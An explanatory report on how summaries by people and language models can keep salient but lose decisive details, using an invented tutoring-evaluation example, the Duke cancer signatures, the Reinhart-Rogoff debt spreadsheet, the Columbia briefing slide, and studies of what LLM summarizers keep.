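# Salience and decisiveness: what summaries of flawed work keep and lose

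## What makes a detail salient and what makes it decisive

Most people read a summary instead of the full document, so they miss whatever the summarizer left out. Doctors, investors and officials have long relied on their colleagues' summaries, and now large language models such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude often write them. *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (2026) describes a large language model as a machine-learning system that picks up linguistic relationships from very large quantities of text by learning to predict the next word. Developers then train the model further on smaller datasets and adjust it towards human preferences and safety requirements.

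*Salience* is how strongly a summarizer, human or machine, treats a piece of content as important, and it shows in what remains as the summary gets shorter. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) measured it by having 13 language models summarize documents in 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 words, then checking which questions about the document could still be answered from each summary. For abstracts of randomized controlled trials (studies that assign patients to treatments by chance), even the 10-word summaries tended to give the topic and the condition under treatment. Study design and statistical significance mostly appeared only at 100 words or more. Three physicians rated the same questions and gave the statistical results 5 out of 5 for importance, while the score inferred from the summaries was 2.5. The researchers warn against treating the human ratings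 as a gold standard, since what people call important may differ from what they would put in a summary. The newest models in the study date from 2024.

A detail is *decisive* if knowing or correcting it changes the verdict on a work's main conclusion. Decisiveness depends on how the conclusion is supported, whether or not anyone summarizes the work. Salience describes how a summarizer behaves, so a decisive detail may or may not be salient.

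### Faithful and still incomplete

Researchers who evaluate summaries usually check *faithfulness*, meaning that the source supports everything in the summary. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) defines faithfulness by its opposite, calling a summary hallucinated if it contains any stretch of words that the input document does not support. To apply this definition, a checker looks in the source for support for each part of the summary, but does not have to look for what the summary leaves out.

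*Coverage* is the amount of the source's content, usually weighted by importance, that appears in the summary. *FineSurE* (2024) calls it completeness and defines it as the inclusion of all key facts from the input. *UniSumEval* (2024) measures both faithfulness and completeness as percentages. Faithfulness is the share of the summary's sentences that are factually correct, and completeness is the share of key facts, from a list validated by human annotators, that a reader can infer from the summary. A summary with ten sentences, all correct, that conveys nine of ten key facts is therefore 100% faithful and 90% complete, but the missing fact may be the one that invalidates the conclusion. Some scoring schemes try to account for this. The rubric in *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (2026) counts "key qualifiers" among the major points a summary should cover. A *qualifier* is a caveat, comparison,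 limit of scope or offsetting fact that a reader needs in order to interpret a result correctly.

An omission is also harder to catch than an invention because, as Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) point out in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, missing information leaves no passage in the output to inspect. Omissions are common. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, studied software that drafts clinical notes from recorded consultations and cite three human audits in which omissions made up 54% to 86.3% of all errors. In finance, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *When Summaries Distort Decisions* that fluent and factually plausible summaries of company filings could lead to a different investment judgment from the one the full filing supported.

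### The counterfactual test

To find out whether a detail is decisive, correct it, leave everything else alone, redo the inference, and see whether the conclusion still stands.

In an invented case, an evaluator reports to a school district that a tutoring programme raised test scores by 6 points on average. The district funds programmes that raise scores by more than 5 points, so the evaluator recommends funding. Six classes of equal size took part. The report's appendix contains the script that computed the average, and its loop over the classes has a bug. It stops one class short, so the figure of 6 is the mean of only the first five classes.

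Correcting the bug means putting the sixth class back. The other five classes have a mean gain of 6, so they contribute 30 points, and if the sixth class gained *x* points, the true mean is (30 + *x*)/6, or 5 + *x*/6. If the sixth class lost 12 points, the true mean is 3 and the case for funding fails. If it gained 5, the true mean is 5.83, so the reported figure is slightly wrong but the recommendation stands. The recommendation holds as long as the sixth class improved at all.

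The report is identical in both cases, including the faulty line of code. A careful reader could find the bug but couldn't tell whether it mattered, because that depends on the sixth class's scores, which the report leaves out.

Rarity is no better as a guide to whether a detail is decisive. The bug takes up one line whether it is fatal or harmless, and important things are often said more than once. When Fox and colleagues mapped 1,791 facts in clinical notes, 32% of them appeared in more than one place. Among the facts that their rubric graded critical and that note-taking software could plausibly get wrong, the share was 51.6%. Clinical severity is not the same as decisiveness, but the two are related, so the figure counts against the assumption that a decisive detail is always mentioned only once.

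The result of the test also depends on the question. If the district funded any programme that raised scores at all, the true mean of 3 would be enough, and skipping the class that lost 12 points would not change the decision. Hsu and Tan (2021), in *Decision-Focused Summarization*, object that summarization methods typically define relevance from the text alone. In their example, a summary of medical notes meant to help a doctor judge the risk of pancreatic cancer includes a knee injury. They propose a standard of "decision faithfulness", under which a summary should lead to the same decision as the full text.

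One test of this idea used restaurant reviews and a model that predicted a restaurant's later rating from its first ten reviews. When the model was given summaries from two text-only systems, its predictions differed from its full-text predictions by a mean squared error of 0.339 and 0.368. With randomly chosen sentences, the error was 0.356. A method that used the model's predictions to choose sentences reduced the error to 0.0005, though this figure is flattering because the same model did the scoring. The near-tie between the text-only systems and random choice is more informative. Both systems predate today's language models, so it shows only that a summarizer can be competent by textual standards and still not help with a particular decision.

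Newer models also disagree about which details are important when no question is stated. Fox and colleagues had two frontier models grade the importance of the same clinical details, and the models agreed barely more than they would by chance (a Cohen's kappa of 0.177, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). With a written rubric, kappa rose to 0.662, although the pair of models and the set of details also changed between the two runs.

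### Relatives of the test

Statisticians have a method closely related to the counterfactual test. *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric* (2020) presents a way to estimate whether dropping a tiny part of a dataset and rerunning the analysis would change the conclusion. The method uses an approximation because trying every small subset would take far too many reruns. According to *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (2024), an influential trial of microcredit (small loans to poor households) covered more than 16,500 households, and removing 15 of them produces a statistically significant result of the opposite sign. This shows how small a flaw would be enough to change the conclusion, but not that the data from those 15 households were wrong.

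Accountants use a less strict test, called *materiality*. *IFRS Practice Statement 2 Making Materiality Judgements*, the IFRS Foundation's non-binding guidance for companies that report under international accounting standards, defines information as material if omitting, misstating or obscuring it could reasonably be expected to influence the decisions of investors and lenders. Information can be material without being able to change a decision by itself, so many material facts are not decisive.

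Under American accounting guidance, size alone does not determine whether an error is material. The SEC, the federal securities regulator, opens its *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* with errors that together overstate a company's net income by 4%. As the Journal of Accountancy (1999) reported, the bulletin treats such a percentage as only the start of the analysis, because even a small misstatement may be material if it turns a loss into a profit. Similarly, in the tutoring case, an error of 0.17 points would leave a reported gain of 6 above the funding threshold but put a reported gain of 5.1 below it.

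Karkehabadi and colleagues propose a method for detecting omissions that resembles the counterfactual test of decisiveness. They change one fact in the source, for instance "three quarters of primary schools" to "two thirds", and measure how much this lowers the probability that a language model assigns to the unchanged summary. A large drop suggests that the summary depends on that fact, whereas the counterfactual test asks whether the *conclusion* depends on it. An omission is dangerous when the conclusion depends on a detail that has no effect on the summary.

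### Three flaws in one report

The tutoring report has two more weaknesses. Some pupils left the programme before the final exam, and the evaluator mentions once that the analysis assumes they were like the pupils who stayed. The evaluator also never compared the tutored pupils with similar pupils who had no tutoring, and the report does not mention a comparison group.

Either weakness may or may not be decisive, depending on the numbers. The examples here treat each weakness separately and assume the mean gain of 6 points is otherwise correct. If one pupil in five left, and the leavers would have gained an average of *y* points, the average over all pupils would be 4.8 + 0.2*y*, which is above 5 only if *y* is above 1. If comparable untutored pupils gained 4 points over the same months just by attending school, tutoring added 2 points and the recommendation fails. If they gained half a point,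 tutoring added 5.5 and the recommendation holds.

The three flaws differ in where a summarizer could find them:

| Flaw | Kind | What the report contains |
|---|---|---|
| Leavers assumed to be like stayers | Stated | A sentence giving the assumption |
| Sixth class skipped | Present but unstated | The faulty loop, and no sentence about it |
| No comparison group | Absent from the text | Nothing |

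When a paper *states* a flaw, a summarizer only has to select that sentence. But a reader has to see why the assumption matters, because a summary that keeps the 6-point gain and drops the assumption is still faithful to the paper in every word.

When a source contains a flaw but doesn't state it, a summarizer has to recognize the flaw before selecting it for the summary. Here that means noticing that the loop covers five classes while the report describes six, and then writing a sentence that appears nowhere in the source. A summarizer that only ranks and shortens existing sentences will never produce that sentence, whatever the word limit.

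When the flaw is something missing from the text, such as a comparison group, the summarizer must know what this sort of evaluation should contain and notice the gap. A verbatim copy of the report would lack the comparison group too, so it makes little sense to blame compression for its absence.

Two flaws can also be decisive together when neither is decisive alone. Suppose the sixth class gained 5 points and the untutored pupils gained 0.9. Correcting only the bug gives a gain of 5.83, and correcting only the missing comparison gives 5.1, both of which clear the threshold. Correcting both gives 4.93, which does not. The Journal of Accountancy reported the same lesson from the SEC's bulletin, that accountants can judge materiality reliably only by looking at items both individually and collectively. A detail that seems harmless when a summarizer checks it alone may still overturn the conclusion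 when combined with another.

### The claim and what would count against it

The claim to be tested is that compression discards exactly the decisive point. In its strong form, this means that summaries lose decisive details more often than harmless details of similar length, position and repetition. The weaker claim, that summaries sometimes lose a decisive detail, is true but not very interesting.

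There is some reason to take the strong reading seriously. A fatal flaw is often a matter of method, and study design and statistical significance were among the things that short summaries of trials tended to leave out. But the same trial abstracts supply a counterexample. Only 26% of them dealt with adverse effects and 40% with biological markers, yet where these topics occurred the models' summaries represented them consistently. An adverse effect can easily be the fact that overturns a recommendation to use a drug. (This is rarity across a collection of documents; a topic that few abstracts mention may still be prominent in the ones that do.)

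The clearest evidence against the claim would be an experiment that plants decisive and harmless flaws of matching size in the same documents and finds that summaries keep the decisive ones at least as often. It would also count against the claim if models missed the skipped class even with the whole report and no length limit, because the loss would then have happened before compression. A summary may also drop the detail but keep its consequence. If a summarizer works out that the true gain is 3 points and writes that the programme misses the threshold, a district official who never hears about the loop still makes the right decision.

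Evidence that summaries lose caveats bears only indirectly on whether they lose decisive details. Omitting a caveat may not change the verdict, so a summarizer could drop most of a document's caveats and still keep every decisive one.

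## Where the decisive error sat in three documented failures

In the tutoring report, a single bug could decide the verdict. Real failed work often has several flaws, and the one people remember may have caused little of the damage. Investigators have examined the three failures below closely enough to show where each flaw was and what readers heard instead.

### The Duke cancer signatures

In late 2006, researchers at Duke University claimed that gene activity could predict which cancer patients would respond to which chemotherapy drugs. They worked mainly from a standard panel of tumour cell lines, for which the US government publishes test results on every chemotherapy drug in use. For each drug, they chose the most sensitive and the most resistant cell lines and picked the genes whose activity differed most between the two groups. They then built a model that used these genes, called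 a signature, to classify patients.

*Discover* magazine named the method one of the top six genetics stories of 2006, and by August 2009 more than 200 papers had cited it. A follow-up study suggested that the predictions might have raised response rates among breast cancer patients from 44% to 70%. A lung cancer trial would use a signature of this kind to choose between two drug combinations for each patient, according to its registry entry.

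In *Deriving chemosensitivity from cell lines*, Baggerly and Coombes (2009) describe trying to help colleagues at the MD Anderson cancer centre in Texas use the method. The published signature for the drug cisplatin listed 45 gene probes, but when they plotted the activity of those probes, the sensitive and resistant cell lines didn't separate. When they moved each probe down one row in the data table, so that row 98 replaced row 97, the lines separated clearly. After the shift, 41 of the 45 probes matched, and the Duke group's software reproduced the published figure exactly.

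The other four probes measured DNA repair genes, which the cisplatin paper had singled out as a biological reason to believe the signature. The software didn't select any of the four, and two weren't even on the type of array that supplied the data, so one of the paper's most quotable details did not come from its analysis.

The row shift is easy to remember, but swapping the labels "sensitive" and "resistant" may have been more harmful. The row shift put the wrong names on the genes, and a model can in principle still predict well despite that. An accurate signature with swapped labels would assign a drug to the patients who would not benefit from it. Baggerly and Coombes do not rank the errors. They found swapped labels for pemetrexed, which the lung cancer trial was using, and for doxorubicin, also called adriamycin. The doxorubicin data file marked a cell line as sensitive even though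 its name stands for "adriamycin resistant".

The doxorubicin test data had further problems. The Duke group reported 23 sensitive and 99 resistant patients, but the public datasets they named as their source contained 94 sensitive and 28 resistant. Only 84 of the 122 samples were distinct, and one of them appeared four times, once as sensitive and three times as resistant. In 2007 the group replied that the labels were accurate and the approach "reproducible and robust". Problems remained after two published corrections. The list that replaced the faulty file had 95 rows but only 80 distinct samples, and six of those appeared under both labels.

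Readers could not have learned most of this from the articles alone. The shifted genes were in supplementary tables. The swapped labels were in a posted data file with no names on its rows or sample columns, so Baggerly and Coombes had to identify 8,958 rows by checking their correlations with public data. One clue was easier to find, since comparing 23 and 99 with 94 and 28 required only the cited datasets.

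The breast cancer follow-up also had an unreported weakness in its design. The laboratory had processed the two treatment groups' samples at different times and on different scanners, so a difference between the groups could have come from the equipment. Baggerly and Coombes found the dates in the headers of the raw data files. The study's best single-drug prediction had a reported accuracy score (area under the curve, where guessing gives 0.5) of 0.943. When Baggerly and Coombes tried to reproduce it, they got 0.348.

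### Reinhart and Rogoff on debt and growth

In *Growth in a Time of Debt* (2010), the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff compared growth in 20 advanced economies at different levels of public debt. For 1946–2009, they reported average annual growth of 2.8% when debt was between 60% and 90% of GDP, and −0.1% when it was higher. Politicians treated this finding as a rule. Congressman Paul Ryan's 2013 budget plan, which the House of Representatives passed, described the research as "conclusive empirical evidence" that debt above 90% significantly harms growth, and cited no other evidence on that question.

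Herndon, Ash and Pollin report in *Does high public debt consistently stifle economic growth?* (2013) that they could not reproduce Reinhart and Rogoff's result from the data the two had posted online. They asked for the working spreadsheet, received it in April 2013, and found three main problems.

The famous one is a range error, much like the bug in the tutoring report. A formula averaged lines 30 to 44 instead of 30 to 49, which dropped Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada and Denmark. Reinhart and Rogoff had also left out the early post-war years for Australia, Canada and New Zealand, when those countries had high debt. Finally, they averaged each country's growth first and then gave every country equal weight, however many years it had spent above the 90% line. Herndon and colleagues instead gave every year equal weight, and they calculated the average under each combination of the three:

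| Problems left in the calculation | Average growth with debt above 90% of GDP |
|---|---|
| None | 2.2% |
| Range error | 1.9% |
| Excluded years | 1.9% |
| Equal country weights | 1.9% |
| Range error and excluded years | 1.7% |
| Range error and equal weights | 1.4% |
| Excluded years and equal weights | 0.3% |
| All three | 0.0% |

A small copying mistake accounts for the remaining step from 0.0% to the published −0.1%.

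Each problem lowers growth by the same 0.3 points on its own, but the published calculation contained all three. The counterfactual test therefore corrects one and leaves the other two in place. Correcting the range error raises growth from 0.0% to only 0.3%, while restoring the excluded years raises it to 1.4% and changing the weights raises it to 1.7%. Each problem's effect can also be averaged over all six orders in which the three could enter the calculation. On the table's rounded figures, the range error then accounts for about 0.3 of the 2.2 points, the excluded years for 0.9 and the weights for 1.0.

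New Zealand explains most of the interaction. Its debt was above 90% for five years, in which growth averaged 2.6%. The exclusions removed four of those years, including three with growth between 7.7% and 11.9%, and kept only 1951, when the economy shrank by 7.6%. Because countries were weighted equally, that single year had a one-seventh weight in the average, the same as Britain's 19 years of 2.4% growth. The range error had much less effect because, of the countries it dropped, only Belgium still had high-debt years in the data. Austria and Denmark never had debt above 90% in the period, and the exclusions had already removed Australia's and Canada's high-debt years.

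The weighting is less clearly a mistake. Herndon and colleagues concede that 19 similar years in one country may not deserve 19 times the weight of a single year elsewhere, though they object that Reinhart and Rogoff never made that argument. A reader who accepts equal weights for countries should see the excluded years as the decisive flaw. Excluding them is harder to defend, because Reinhart and Rogoff kept the United States' four high-debt years from the same period, and its economy shrank in three of them.

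The answer also depends on the statistic. Reinhart and Rogoff replied that they had always relied more on medians. Their published median growth was 2.9% in the band from 60% to 90% and 1.6% above it. When they restored the missing data and kept their own weights, the median above 90% rose to 2.5%. Weighting by year gives 2.3%, so equal weights did not cause the drop in the medians. On either measure, growth is still somewhat lower at high debt. The corrections remove the sudden fall at 90%, which had made the paper useful to people arguing for austerity.

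The range error was in an unpublished file. The paper left out the early years for the three countries without disclosing it, and gave no justification for the weights. The nearest thing to a warning was a remark in the working-paper version that Australia and New Zealand had seen "no growth deterioration" at very high debt, mostly just after the war. That remark seems inconsistent with the −7.9% used for New Zealand in the calculation, but a reader would have needed the country figures to notice.

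Summaries of the critique can also mislead. When Herndon and colleagues first posted it in April 2013, their abstract listed coding errors first. The journal version puts the excluded data first, but its abstract still gives only the combined effect of the three problems. Someone who reads only the abstract could easily conclude that a spreadsheet error produced the whole result.

### The Columbia briefing slide

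The Duke and debt papers did not state their errors, so summarizing the text could not have removed them. The engineers who assessed the damage to the space shuttle Columbia, however, wrote down the decisive point.

On 16 January 2003, about 82 seconds after Columbia's launch, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and hit the left wing. While the shuttle was in orbit, engineers estimated the damage to its heat-resistant tiles with a model called Crater. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) reproduces one of their briefing slides, titled "Review Of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration". The title's reassurance was based on earlier tests, in which Crater had predicted deeper damage than the foam caused.

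The last line on the slide reads "Volume of ramp is 1920cu in vs 3 cu in for test". The ramp is the part of the tank's insulation that the foam came from. By the engineers' estimate, the piece that hit Columbia was 640 times larger than the pieces in the test data. Later analysis reduced the ratio to 400. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, Boeing analysts made two estimates of the foam's size on the weekend after launch. The larger, 20 by 16 by 6 inches, matches the slide's 1,920 cubic inches. The smaller, 20 by 20 by 2 inches, would still have made the foam about 270 times larger than the test pieces.

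Edward Tufte, a Yale specialist in the presentation of information, counted six levels of hierarchy for the slide's 11 simple sentences. The size comparison was a sub-point at the bottom. Just above it, the engineers had written that the flight condition was "significantly outside of test database", but they used "significant" or "significantly" five times on the slide, with meanings that ranged from detectable to catastrophic. Tufte suggested retitling the slide "Review of Test Data Indicates Irrelevance of Two Models".

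The briefing also got shorter as it moved up the organization. Engineers had trimmed it to fit the schedule, but it still took 40 minutes. At the meeting of the Mission Management Team, which made the decisions about the flight, it became a three-minute discussion. The Board concluded that explanations and supporting information tend to drop out as analysts' findings pass up to senior leaders, and that a senior manager could easily have read the slide without realizing it concerned a threat to life.

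A better summary, with the slide's last line moved to the top, might not have saved the crew, because shuttle managers had formed their view without the slide. On 17 January, before any analysis had begun, they were saying that the strike posed no safety issue. They later refused the engineers' request for images of the wing. In recordings of the management meetings, the leader hurries towards the conclusion that the flight was in no danger.

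The slide was also about the wrong part of the wing. The fatal breach was in the leading edge, according to the Board's executive summary, republished by Spaceflight Now. The leading edge had reinforced carbon panels instead of tiles. On 17 January, a contractor's manager called this material "extremely resilient to impact type damage" in an e-mail. Investigators settled the matter only after the accident, in a test on 7 July, when a 0.76 kg piece of foam punched a hole about 40 cm square in one of the panels, as Warwick reported for the aviation site FlightGlobal.

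The size gap was therefore decisive for the slide's own conclusion, because it left the claim about the tiles without support. It did not show that the wing had a hole. To find that out, the engineers would have had to look at the panels too. The Board found that the information available during the mission was enough to determine the effect of the strike on both tiles and panels (the passage is also on Spaceflight Now).

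### What retraction records show

Three cases are too few to show whether fatal errors are usually in appendices and spreadsheets or in plain view. A large dataset of failed papers might show this, but existing datasets mostly record why a paper failed, not where the error was.

*Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) breaks down 12,651 retracted papers by the reasons given in their retraction notices, and some papers had more than one. Errors or unreliable results were a reason for 27% of the papers, paper mills or corrupt peer review for 22%, copied or altered images for 17%, plagiarism for 11%, duplicate publication for 10%, and faked data for 7%. Some of these categories make the location of the problem obvious. An altered image is in a figure, and corrupt peer review is outside the paper. But the category of errors would cover both a false assumption in the methods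 section and a shifted row in a supplementary table.

*The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia* (2025) sorts retractions into eight groups of reasons, none of which is based on where in the paper the error occurred. It also notes that a retraction over authorship or ethics does not necessarily mean the findings are wrong. Bulk retractions can further distort the counts. In 2011 a single conference retracted more than 1,200 abstracts, and *Are Widely Known Findings Easier to Retract?* (2025) excludes such batches from its analysis.

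Papers that authors withdraw from arXiv, a website for research that has usually not yet been peer reviewed, are a more promising source because the authors often leave a comment. *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs* (2025) started with 6,018 withdrawals in a category for critical errors, such as flawed experiments, incorrect analyses and broken proofs. Many comments were as vague as "withdrawn due to some mistakes". The researchers used language models to select comments that clearly specified the error, which left 1,225 cases, about a fifth. Sorting these by where the error occurred could give a first estimate, though only for errors that authors recognized and were willing to describe.

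Even that estimate would probably miss many errors in code and data. Baggerly and Coombes cite a survey of 18 quantitative papers in *Nature Genetics*, a journal that required authors to deposit their raw data. The results of 10 were not reproducible even in principle. Outsiders who cannot rerun an analysis are unlikely to find a shifted row in it.

### Why famous cases mislead

The Duke, debt and Columbia cases are famous partly because people missed the flaw when it mattered. Suppose 1,000 reports each contain a decisive flaw, and the summaries of 950 of them mention it. Readers reject those 950 reports, and hardly anyone writes about them. The famous cases all come from the other 50. Anyone who studied only those 50 would conclude that summaries always lose the decisive detail, even though 95% of the summaries included it.

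Attention is very uneven even among retracted papers. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* sampled 400 retracted papers at random and counted citations from works published at least a year after the retraction. One paper received 637 of the 2,210 citations, while the median paper received one citation.

Famous cases also leave out flaws that nobody could trace. Herndon and colleagues found the range error because Reinhart and Rogoff sent them the spreadsheet, and Baggerly and Coombes could work on the Duke signatures because the group had posted data. People studied the Columbia slide closely because the shuttle was lost. If the foam had missed the wing, probably nobody would count the same slide, with the same line at the bottom, as a failure.

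## How summarizers choose what to keep

Knowing how summarizers select content helps predict which decisive details they might drop, though famous failures can't show how often this happens. Early programs followed explicit rules, so anyone could check why a program kept one sentence and dropped another. Language models don't give sentences visible scores, so researchers have to infer a model's selection criteria from its summaries.

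### Counting words and links

Automatic summarization began with word counts. In 1958 Hans Peter Luhn suggested that the sentences most likely to represent a document are those containing its most important words, and later systems mostly found those words by counting. *A Simple Theoretical Model of Importance for Summarization* (Peyrard, 2018) describes several of these systems, including SumBasic (2007), which scored each sentence by the average frequency of its words. These systems were *extractive*, meaning that they only copied whole sentences from the source.

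Words such as "the" are frequent in every document, so raw counts can mislead. A common remedy is to give each word a weight of log(*N*/*n*), where *N* is the number of documents in a large collection and *n* is the number that contain the word. A word that occurs in nearly every document gets a weight close to zero, and a rare medical term gets a high one.

Erkan and Radev (2011), in *LexRank*, used these weights to compare whole sentences. Their program links two sentences if their weighted words overlap enough. A sentence with many links is *central*, and the program treats the most central sentences as the most important. Erkan and Radev took the idea from social networks, where a person's prestige depends on how many friends they have and also on who those friends are. Each sentence *u* therefore gets a score *p* that depends on the scores of the sentences linked to it:

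*p*(*u*) = Σ *p*(*v*) / deg(*v*)

The sum covers every sentence *v* linked to *u*, including *u* itself, and deg(*v*) is the number of links *v* has, so each sentence divides its score equally among its links. LexRank came first in more than one task at a 2004 evaluation of summarizers, and researchers still compare language models with TextRank, a similar method from the same year.

Suppose the tutoring report consisted of the five sentences below, and the summarizer linked any two that shared a content word, ignoring words such as "the" and "who". (LexRank measures the overlap more finely.)

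| | Sentence | Linked to | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The tutoring programme raised pupils' test scores by 6 points on average. | B, C, D, E | 0.26 |
| B | The average gain in test scores exceeded the district's threshold of 5 points. | A, C, D | 0.21 |
| C | Test scores rose across the programme. | A, B, D | 0.21 |
| D | The district should fund the tutoring programme. | A, B, C | 0.21 |
| E | The analysis assumes that pupils who left resembled those who stayed. | A | 0.11 |

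If we count each sentence's link to itself, A has five links, B, C and D have four each, and E has two, for a total of 19. When every link runs both ways and the network is in one piece, the equation's solution gives each sentence a score equal to its share of all the links, so A gets 5/19 and E gets 2/19. This satisfies the equation for E, which receives a fifth of A's 5/19 and half of its own 2/19, for a total of 2/19.

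Plain word counts give the same result. The content words in E occur an average of 1.2 times each in the passage, compared with 1.8 to 2.5 for the other sentences. With either method, a four-sentence summary would omit only the assumption.

E ranks last because of its vocabulary. If the evaluator had written "The average test scores for the tutoring programme leave out pupils who left", the sentence would share a word with each of the others, and all five would tie at 0.2. A harmless sentence such as "Lessons took place on Tuesday afternoons" would be just as easy to drop, because it shares no content word with the rest. Centrality can therefore make a summarizer lose decisive details more often than harmless ones only if authors tend to describe flaws in more unusual words. That seems quite likely, since a word like "assumes" describes the method, while most of a report's sentences are about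 its subject and results.

Something similar happens in Erkan and Radev's example, 11 sentences of 1998 news about weapons inspections in Iraq. At their lowest threshold, the top sentence, which reports that Iraq refuses to resume cooperation, has links to eight of the other ten. Two sentences have only one link each, and both limit what a reader should conclude from the rest. One gives Iraq's condition for dealing with the Security Council. The other begins with "Nevertheless" and reports that Russia's foreign minister, who opposed air strikes, still wanted Iraq to work with the inspectors.

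Low scores for outlying sentences were mostly an advantage for Erkan and Radev, who summarized groups of articles about the same event. An unrelated article could easily slip into a group, and they wanted its sentences to score low.

### When the unexpected counts

Peyrard's theory gives unusual content a better chance of being kept. It treats a text as a collection of small pieces of information, called semantic units, and describes a summary with three quantities. *Redundancy* is low when the summary spreads its space over many different units. *Relevance* is high when the summary uses units that are common in the source. *Informativeness* is high when the reader didn't already know or expect the summary's units.

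Relevance and informativeness can conflict, so the theory needs a way to trade one against the other. Let *d* be a unit's share of the source and *k* its share of the reader's background knowledge. Peyrard requires that, of two equally familiar units, the one more common in the source is more important, and that of two units equally common in the source, the less familiar one is more important. With two technical conditions added, only one kind of formula is possible:

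importance = *d*^α / (*C* · *k*^β)

Here α and β are the weights on relevance and informativeness, and *C* makes the importance of all units add up to 1. The best summary matches this distribution as closely as possible with as little repetition as possible.

Suppose the tutoring report did mention its bug. "Test scores rose" might make up 10% of the report and 20% of what a district official expects to read. "The script skips a class" might make up 1% of the report and 0.05% of what the official expects. With α and β both set to 1, the ratio *d*/*k* is 0.5 for the rise in scores and 20 for the bug. The bug is therefore 40 times as important, although the report mentions it a tenth as often.

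However, a remark that the evaluator wrote the report on a train might be just as rare and unexpected, and it would also score 20. Surprising details score high on informativeness, but many have no bearing on the conclusion. The formula can account for a reader's question by lowering *k* for units related to it, which makes them more important. If an official asked about the calculation, the bug's score would rise and the train's would stay the same. But if the report never mentions the bug, the bug's *d* is zero, and so is its importance.

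Peyrard tested the theory on news articles, with single words as the units, by measuring how closely its ranking of summaries matched that of human assessors (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). The full score reached 0.294, compared with 0.212 for relevance alone, 0.091 for informativeness alone, and 0.201 for LexRank. The improvement can't be due to surprising words, because this test gave every word in the source the same background probability. In a second test, the background was articles the reader was assumed to have read, so some words were more familiar than others. There the full score reached 0.211, compared with 0.192 for relevance alone. Some of this small gain may come from penalizing repetition.

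### What models keep and what experts want

A language model's priorities come from training, so nobody has to choose α or β. The experiment with shrinking summaries described at the start of this report, from *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models*, was an attempt to infer those priorities. The 13 models summarized four kinds of text: abstracts of clinical trials, related-work sections from papers on language technology, discussion sections from astrophysics papers, and meeting transcripts.

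To measure what the summaries kept, the researchers had GPT-4o read a sample of them and write questions answered in them, such as what treatment a trial tested. Another model answered each question from the full text and split the answer into single claims. An automatic checker then counted how many of those claims the summary supported. If the summary supported three of four claims, the score was 0.75.

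This method works for kinds of information that recur in many documents. GPT-4o was instructed to write questions that most texts of the same kind could answer, so "Does the script cover all six classes?" would not have qualified. Because GPT-4o worked from the summaries, it was also unlikely to write a question about a subject they never mentioned.

When a model summarized the same text five times, it mostly chose the same claims. Agreement was about 0.80 for trials and 0.75 for the other texts, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. A reader who asks the same model for a second summary to catch what the first one missed will therefore probably get the same omissions.

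The researchers also asked 18 experts and the models to rate the importance of each question from 1 to 5. The table compares these ratings with a score for what the models' summaries contained, converted to the same scale. The researchers chose the questions in the table as illustrations, so these may be more striking than average.

| Question | In the summaries | Models' ratings | Experts' ratings |
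|---|---|---|---|
| Trials: the main outcome | 4.6 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Trials: implications and recommendations | 4.6 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| Trials: how the study selected and divided participants | 3.7 | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| Trials: results of the treatment group against the control group | 3.2 | 4.6 | 5.0 |
| Trials: significant statistical results | 2.5 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| Astrophysics: limitations of the study | 1.1 | 3.6 | 2.3 |

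The second and fourth rows should worry anyone who relies on such summaries. The models were better at keeping a trial's recommendations than the comparison that should justify them, and the physicians wanted the reverse. One physician called the implications "a job for the reader to decide". But the way a trial selected and divided its participants, which can easily be the decisive weakness, scored higher in the summaries than in the physicians' ratings.

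As the last row shows, the models rated limitations as fairly important but almost always left them out. The experts rated limitations at 2.3. One astrophysicist wrote that a summary doesn't need them, and another would include them only if there was space, so many human summaries would presumably omit them too.

Across the four kinds of text, the correlation between what models kept and what experts valued averaged only 0.24. However, the experts often disagreed with one another. Their ratings correlated at 0.60 for meetings and 0.46 for trials, but only 0.26 for related-work sections and 0.16 for astrophysics, so a model could hardly have matched all the astrophysicists at once. Trials are a fairer test because the experts agreed more, and there the models averaged 0.25, lower than the 0.31 for summaries put together at random.

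The scores are for 200-word summaries of trial abstracts that averaged only 290 words, so even random selection kept much of the text. This makes the comparison weaker evidence against the models than it seems, but it still provides no evidence that their priorities were close to the physicians'.

GPT-4o's direct ratings of importance correlated with the experts' ratings at 0.53, while its summaries correlated with them at 0.25. Asking a model what is important is a poor way to predict what its summaries will leave out. Across the models, ratings and summaries correlated at 0.33 on average, and the highest correlation was 0.56, for GPT-4o-mini.

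### How far models are from word counts

Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters to an LLM?*, compared language models with the older methods. They had seven models summarize 3,000 news articles, 819 chat conversations and 100 French call-centre dialogues. Each model summarized each text at ten lengths, from 10 to 100 words, which gave 274,330 summaries. They scored each word's importance by the share of the ten summaries that contained it, so a word in only one summary scored 0.1. About half of the scores were that low, and only 6% to 8% were 0.8 or higher.

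The models ranked words in broadly similar ways, and their rankings differed greatly from those of simple word frequency and TextRank. By this measure, summaries written by people fell between the models and these older methods.

Part of the gap with the frequency method may exist simply because that method used raw counts, which in English put words like "the" near the top, while the models mostly gave such words low scores. This is less likely to explain the gap with TextRank, which picks out keywords.

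Named people, organizations and the main events got the highest scores. In the news articles, "international", "criminal" and "court" were among the top words. Peripheral background and function words, including "but", "if" and "whether", got the lowest scores. Writers often use those three words to introduce a qualification, but a summary can express it in other words, so their low scores don't show that the qualification was lost.

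Scoring single words is crude because it gives no credit for a paraphrase. If a report says that a script "skips" a class and the summary says it "omits" one, "skips" scores zero. A flaw may also lie in a combination of ordinary words. Neither "five" nor "classes" stands out, and a reader notices the problem only by remembering that there were six.

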